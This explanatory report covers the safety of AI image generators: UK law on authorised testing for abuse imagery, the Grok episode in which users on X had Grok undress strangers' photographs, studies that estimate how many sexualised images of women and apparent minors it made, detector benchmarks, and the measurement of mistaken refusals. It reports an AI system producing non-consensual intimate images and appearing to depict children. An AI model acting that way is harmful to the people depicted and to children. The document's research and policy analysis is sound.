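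Developers can instead measure the "sexual" score on pictures of adults and the "minor" score on ordinary pictures of children, then estimate how the two would perform together. This estimate assumes that their errors are unrelated, which nobody can check without the combined images. Developers can also use a specialist's classifier. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes running one from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, on uploaded content. But a classifier that works well on uploaded photographs may work less well on pictures from a new generator. OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, though its results for Images 2.5 don't list them separately.

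The British government has tried to make proper testing possible, arguing in a memorandum published by the UK Parliament that without it developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked. Its original bill allowed tests only in connection with generators built to make child abuse images. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) introduced a broader version that also covers non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography.

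The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a government minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to offences including making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing prohibited drawings of them, and creating fake intimate images of adults. This fills a gap in the older research defence, which does not cover making an image. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, and make it a crime to break the conditions.

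These powers took effect on 29 June 2026, but a tester has no defence until the minister has made the regulations and authorised that tester. A safety team that starts testing before then could still be prosecuted, even though Parliament has approved the idea.

The same act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The official text still lists that offence as not in force. Once it takes effect, researchers who want to study such a tool will need the defence too, and the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives this as one of the defence's purposes.

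Each time a safeguard fails during authorised testing, the model produces another illegal image, which could resemble a real child, so testers will need strict rules for storing and deleting these images. If authorisation is slow or expensive, large companies will get it more easily than small ones or independent researchers. A British legal defence also does not protect testers from prosecution in the United States, where many of the companies and their servers are.

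The government announced the plan as a way for technology companies and child-safety charities to test models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, though some campaigners said more was needed. One limit is that testing is optional, so a company can avoid learning how often its safeguards fail by not applying.

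## How deployed image generators have performed

OpenAI measured its published error rates on hostile prompts written for testing. Grok provides better evidence of how a generator performs in ordinary use, because it posts many of its pictures publicly on X, where outsiders can count them.

### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

Users on X could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and Grok's account would post the result in the same thread. In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's separate website, and during December users on X increasingly asked Grok to undress people, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* dates the launch of a new image-editing feature on X to 29 December. Two days later Elon Musk posted a picture of himself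 in a bikini, made with Grok. A New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 20,000 images and 50,000 requests between 25 December and 1 January. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53 per cent of the images, and 81 per cent of those people were women. About 95 per cent of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to someone else's post, so few of these users could have been editing pictures of themselves. Plain requests worked, so users didn't need to trick the software.

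The best-known estimate, that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026), an OpenAI model scored each image for sexualised content, realism and the presence of a minor, and people then checked every image the model flagged as showing a child. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, 101 of which appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show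 children.

The sample is large enough that the larger estimate has a sampling error of only about 1 per cent. The smaller estimate is based on only 101 images, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. Nobody checked the images that the OpenAI model did not flag, so the smaller estimate would also be too low if the model missed some children.

CCDH's total of 3 million depends heavily on its definition of "sexualised", which covered people in underwear or swimwear and so included some pictures that many viewers would find ordinary. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* points out that CCDH also did not analyse the prompts, so it could not tell whether a photograph was already sexual before Grok edited it. The total therefore counts pictures, and the number of people wronged is unknown. Conger and colleagues used a narrower measure. They ran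 two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images were sexualised pictures of women.

X first responded by limiting images from Grok's X account to paying subscribers from 9 January, but the separate Grok app stayed free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January the company announced its block on editing real people into revealing clothing. The next morning, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images with a button on X and on Grok's website, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*.

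AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10 per cent by 13–14 January. Much of that fall must have come before the announced block could take effect. xAI may already have added filters, or the paywall may have driven away the people requesting such images.

Governments reacted quickly. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened another on 12 January, the day Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. By the end of the month, 35 US attorneys general had written to xAI, and the EU had begun a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. A Dutch court later threatened fines of €100,000 a day if Grok generated nude images of people without their explicit consent, according to Particle News' *Dutch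 court orders Grok to halt nonconsensual nude images*. Victims, including a British MP and several families in the United States, have also sued. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for these and other claims, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

The written rule was partly to blame. xAI's policy at the time banned pornographic likenesses but didn't explicitly mention undressing, and a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini is arguably not pornography. Even a classifier that enforced the policy perfectly could have allowed many of these images. The rule on images of children was clear, since X says it has zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation, but the checks failed to enforce it.

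The scale of the episode came from product decisions. xAI made the editing tool free to everyone, let users edit strangers' photographs, and posted the results where the friends and colleagues of the person pictured might see them. Charging for the tool made users easier to identify, which xAI said was the aim, but did not change what images it would produce.

### What still got through in February and March

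*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) measured Grok's public output after these changes. X had refused the researchers access to its data for research, so they used ten accounts to sample Grok's replies between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

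An open-source model, Qwen3.5, examined each conversation and compared the pictures before and after editing. It classified conversations by whether the user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and whether Grok had complied, and flagged 2,643. One researcher reviewed all of these, which spared colleagues from seeing the material, and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the 50,041 conversations. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those cases lowers the share to 2.94 per cent.

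CCDH counted pictures of people in little clothing, whatever the user had asked for, while Fontana and colleagues counted explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. The difference between their figures, 65 per cent and 3 per cent, therefore doesn't show that the problem shrank. Fontana and colleagues have no figures from before January, so they can't say whether xAI's measures helped, but their data show that the January block kept failing for the whole five weeks.

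The true share may be higher than 3 per cent. To test Qwen3.5, three of the researchers labelled 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it had passed. The reported recall of about 98 per cent implies that it missed one case. In the full data, it passed about eighteen times as many conversations as it flagged, so one miss per 100 passed conversations would mean roughly 470 missed cases and raise the share to about 4 per cent. A single case is too few for a reliable estimate, but missed cases could easily change the share by more than the difference between 2.94 and 3.05 per cent. The images that had disappeared before the analysis may also have included a higher proportion of violations than the rest, since X could have removed some of them for breaking its rules.

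People who use Grok this way mostly want an ordinary photograph made somewhat more revealing. About 60 per cent of the confirmed cases involved more revealing clothing, and 42 per cent involved removing clothing or adding nudity, with many cases counted in both categories. A classifier that checks only for nudity in the finished picture will miss many of these cases.

Most cases (86 per cent) targeted one person, and 81 per cent of the people shown appeared to be women. Qwen3.5 classed 23 per cent as private individuals, but it assigned people's public roles correctly only about half the time, so that figure is rough.

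The most useful finding for a company may be that nine of the 839 users accounted for a fifth of the 1,526 cases, or about 34 each. Even a classifier that often misses individual requests would have flagged each of those nine accounts many times. Suspending such accounts is a product decision that doesn't depend on a better classifier.

### Harmful pictures that contain nothing explicit

FVH-Bench, a test by Zhu and colleagues, covers images that are dangerous because of what people can do with them. It shows how a generator can refuse nudity and still produce a great deal of harmful material. Its 669 prompts are requests for images that would help someone carry out a dangerous act, fabricate evidence, imitate an app or website, borrow the authority of an institution, or make harmful content more persuasive. Only one of the ten subjects they cover is sexual content and exploitation. The others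 include fraud, medical misinformation and forged identity documents.

Zhu and colleagues sent the prompts to 11 generators from five developers. On average, the generators refused 2.45 per cent of them. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38 per cent, but the images it made also scored highest for carrying out the harmful purpose, averaging 4.93 out of 5. AI models assigned the scores, which closely matched human ratings on a sample of 300 images.

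In OpenAI's own adversarial tests of its recent generators, fewer than 2 per cent of prompts produced a prohibited image that a user would have seen. A test that found a different rate could also be right, since each result depends on what the testers counted as a violation.

The table repeats the results for Llama Guard 4 and GPT-5.4 and adds those for the other detectors that Zhu and colleagues tested on the same 700 images.

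| Detector | Harmful images caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture only | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL, one general judgment | 49.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, one general judgment | 62.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL, separate checks | 80.4% | 0% |
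| GPT-5.4, separate checks | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless images at almost the same rate, so its verdicts could not be used to tell them apart. This result doesn't show that it is bad at detecting nudity or gore. Qwen3-VL, a small model, went from catching half the harmful images to catching four-fifths, without any retraining, once the separate checks specified what to look for. Its improvement suggests that much of the failure came from the rule.

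### Tools outside the large companies' control

Even if every large company fixed its generator, people could still make intimate images of others without their consent. Ding and colleagues sort the technologies involved into eleven categories, including training data, models, app stores, search engines, web hosting and payment services. A company that runs an image generator controls only a few of these.

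One investigation that Ding and colleagues cite found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. Together the apps had 705 million downloads, although some users probably wanted them for other features. There are also almost 35,000 open-weight models retrained to imitate particular people, most of them for making sexual images. When one site that hosted such models banned those depicting real people, users copied more than 5,000 of them to another site.

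The specialist sites depend on ordinary businesses. An audit of 85 nudification websites found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery services to 62 of them. In May 2025 the largest site for sexual deepfakes closed after a service provider cut it off. Few laws make use of this dependence. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws and found that most were aimed at individuals and only five explicitly covered technology companies.

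Judging by the Grok figures, refusals by the large companies probably make a difference even if determined users can go elsewhere. At its peak in 2023, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos, according to Conger and colleagues. Grok produced at least forty times as many sexualised images in nine days, although the comparison is loose because videos take more work than single pictures. Many of Grok's users would probably never have looked for a specialist site.

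### Mistaken refusals

CCDH, the New York Times, and Fontana and colleagues all counted images that Grok had made, so their results don't measure how often it refused lawful requests.

Minnesota's ban on nudification tools produced some indirect evidence. MPR News (2026) reports that xAI warned in its lawsuit that it would limit its services in the state, which would restrict satire, creative projects and the restoration or animation of family photographs. xAI also argued that the law could cover shirtless men, harmless swimwear pictures and an image of two American politicians as sumo wrestlers, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law*. These are a litigant's predictions, and the attorney general's office replied that xAI's evidence of harm was a single declaration with no concrete detail.

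After Minnesota's nudification law took effect in August, xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in the state and added restrictions to Grok's image tool there. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that moderation of image-editing prompts from the state rose by more than 10 per cent. This figure comes from xAI and doesn't measure how often Grok blocks harmless edits. If Grok had been blocking 50 of every 1,000 edits, a 10 per cent rise would mean blocking 55, and any number of the extra five could be harmless.

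xAI's own rules already banned nudifying real people everywhere. If it could disable the capability in one state, leaving it available in the other forty-nine looks like a product decision. xAI could answer that the Minnesota restrictions also block lawful edits and that this is why it did not apply them nationally. It would need to publish the refused requests, or at least a reviewed sample of them, to show that. It is also unclear whether xAI restored the features after the appeals court suspended the law in October.

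The study by Fontana and colleagues provides the closest estimate of a false-refusal rate on real traffic, though it wasn't designed to measure one. Qwen3.5 flagged 2,643 conversations, and the human reviewer overturned 1,117 of those flags. If X had used Qwen3.5 to block images automatically, it would have wrongly refused about 2.3 per cent of permitted images, and 42 per cent of its refusals would have been mistakes. But some of the 1,117 were probably borderline, and another reviewer might have confirmed more of the flags.

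The harmless images in FVH-Bench are posters, records and similar items, so they don't cover swimwear or medical nudity, and OpenAI's results for Images 2.5 omit false refusals. These sources don't report how often any major generator refuses a breast-examination diagram, a picture of a mastectomy scar, a life drawing or a swimsuit advertisement.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run, since the requests are lawful and the testers would only have to count refusals. While xAI's restrictions applied in Minnesota, researchers could have used them as a natural experiment by sending the same few hundred harmless requests from Minneapolis and from neighboring Wisconsin. The difference in refusal rates would have shown how often the restrictions blocked harmless requests.
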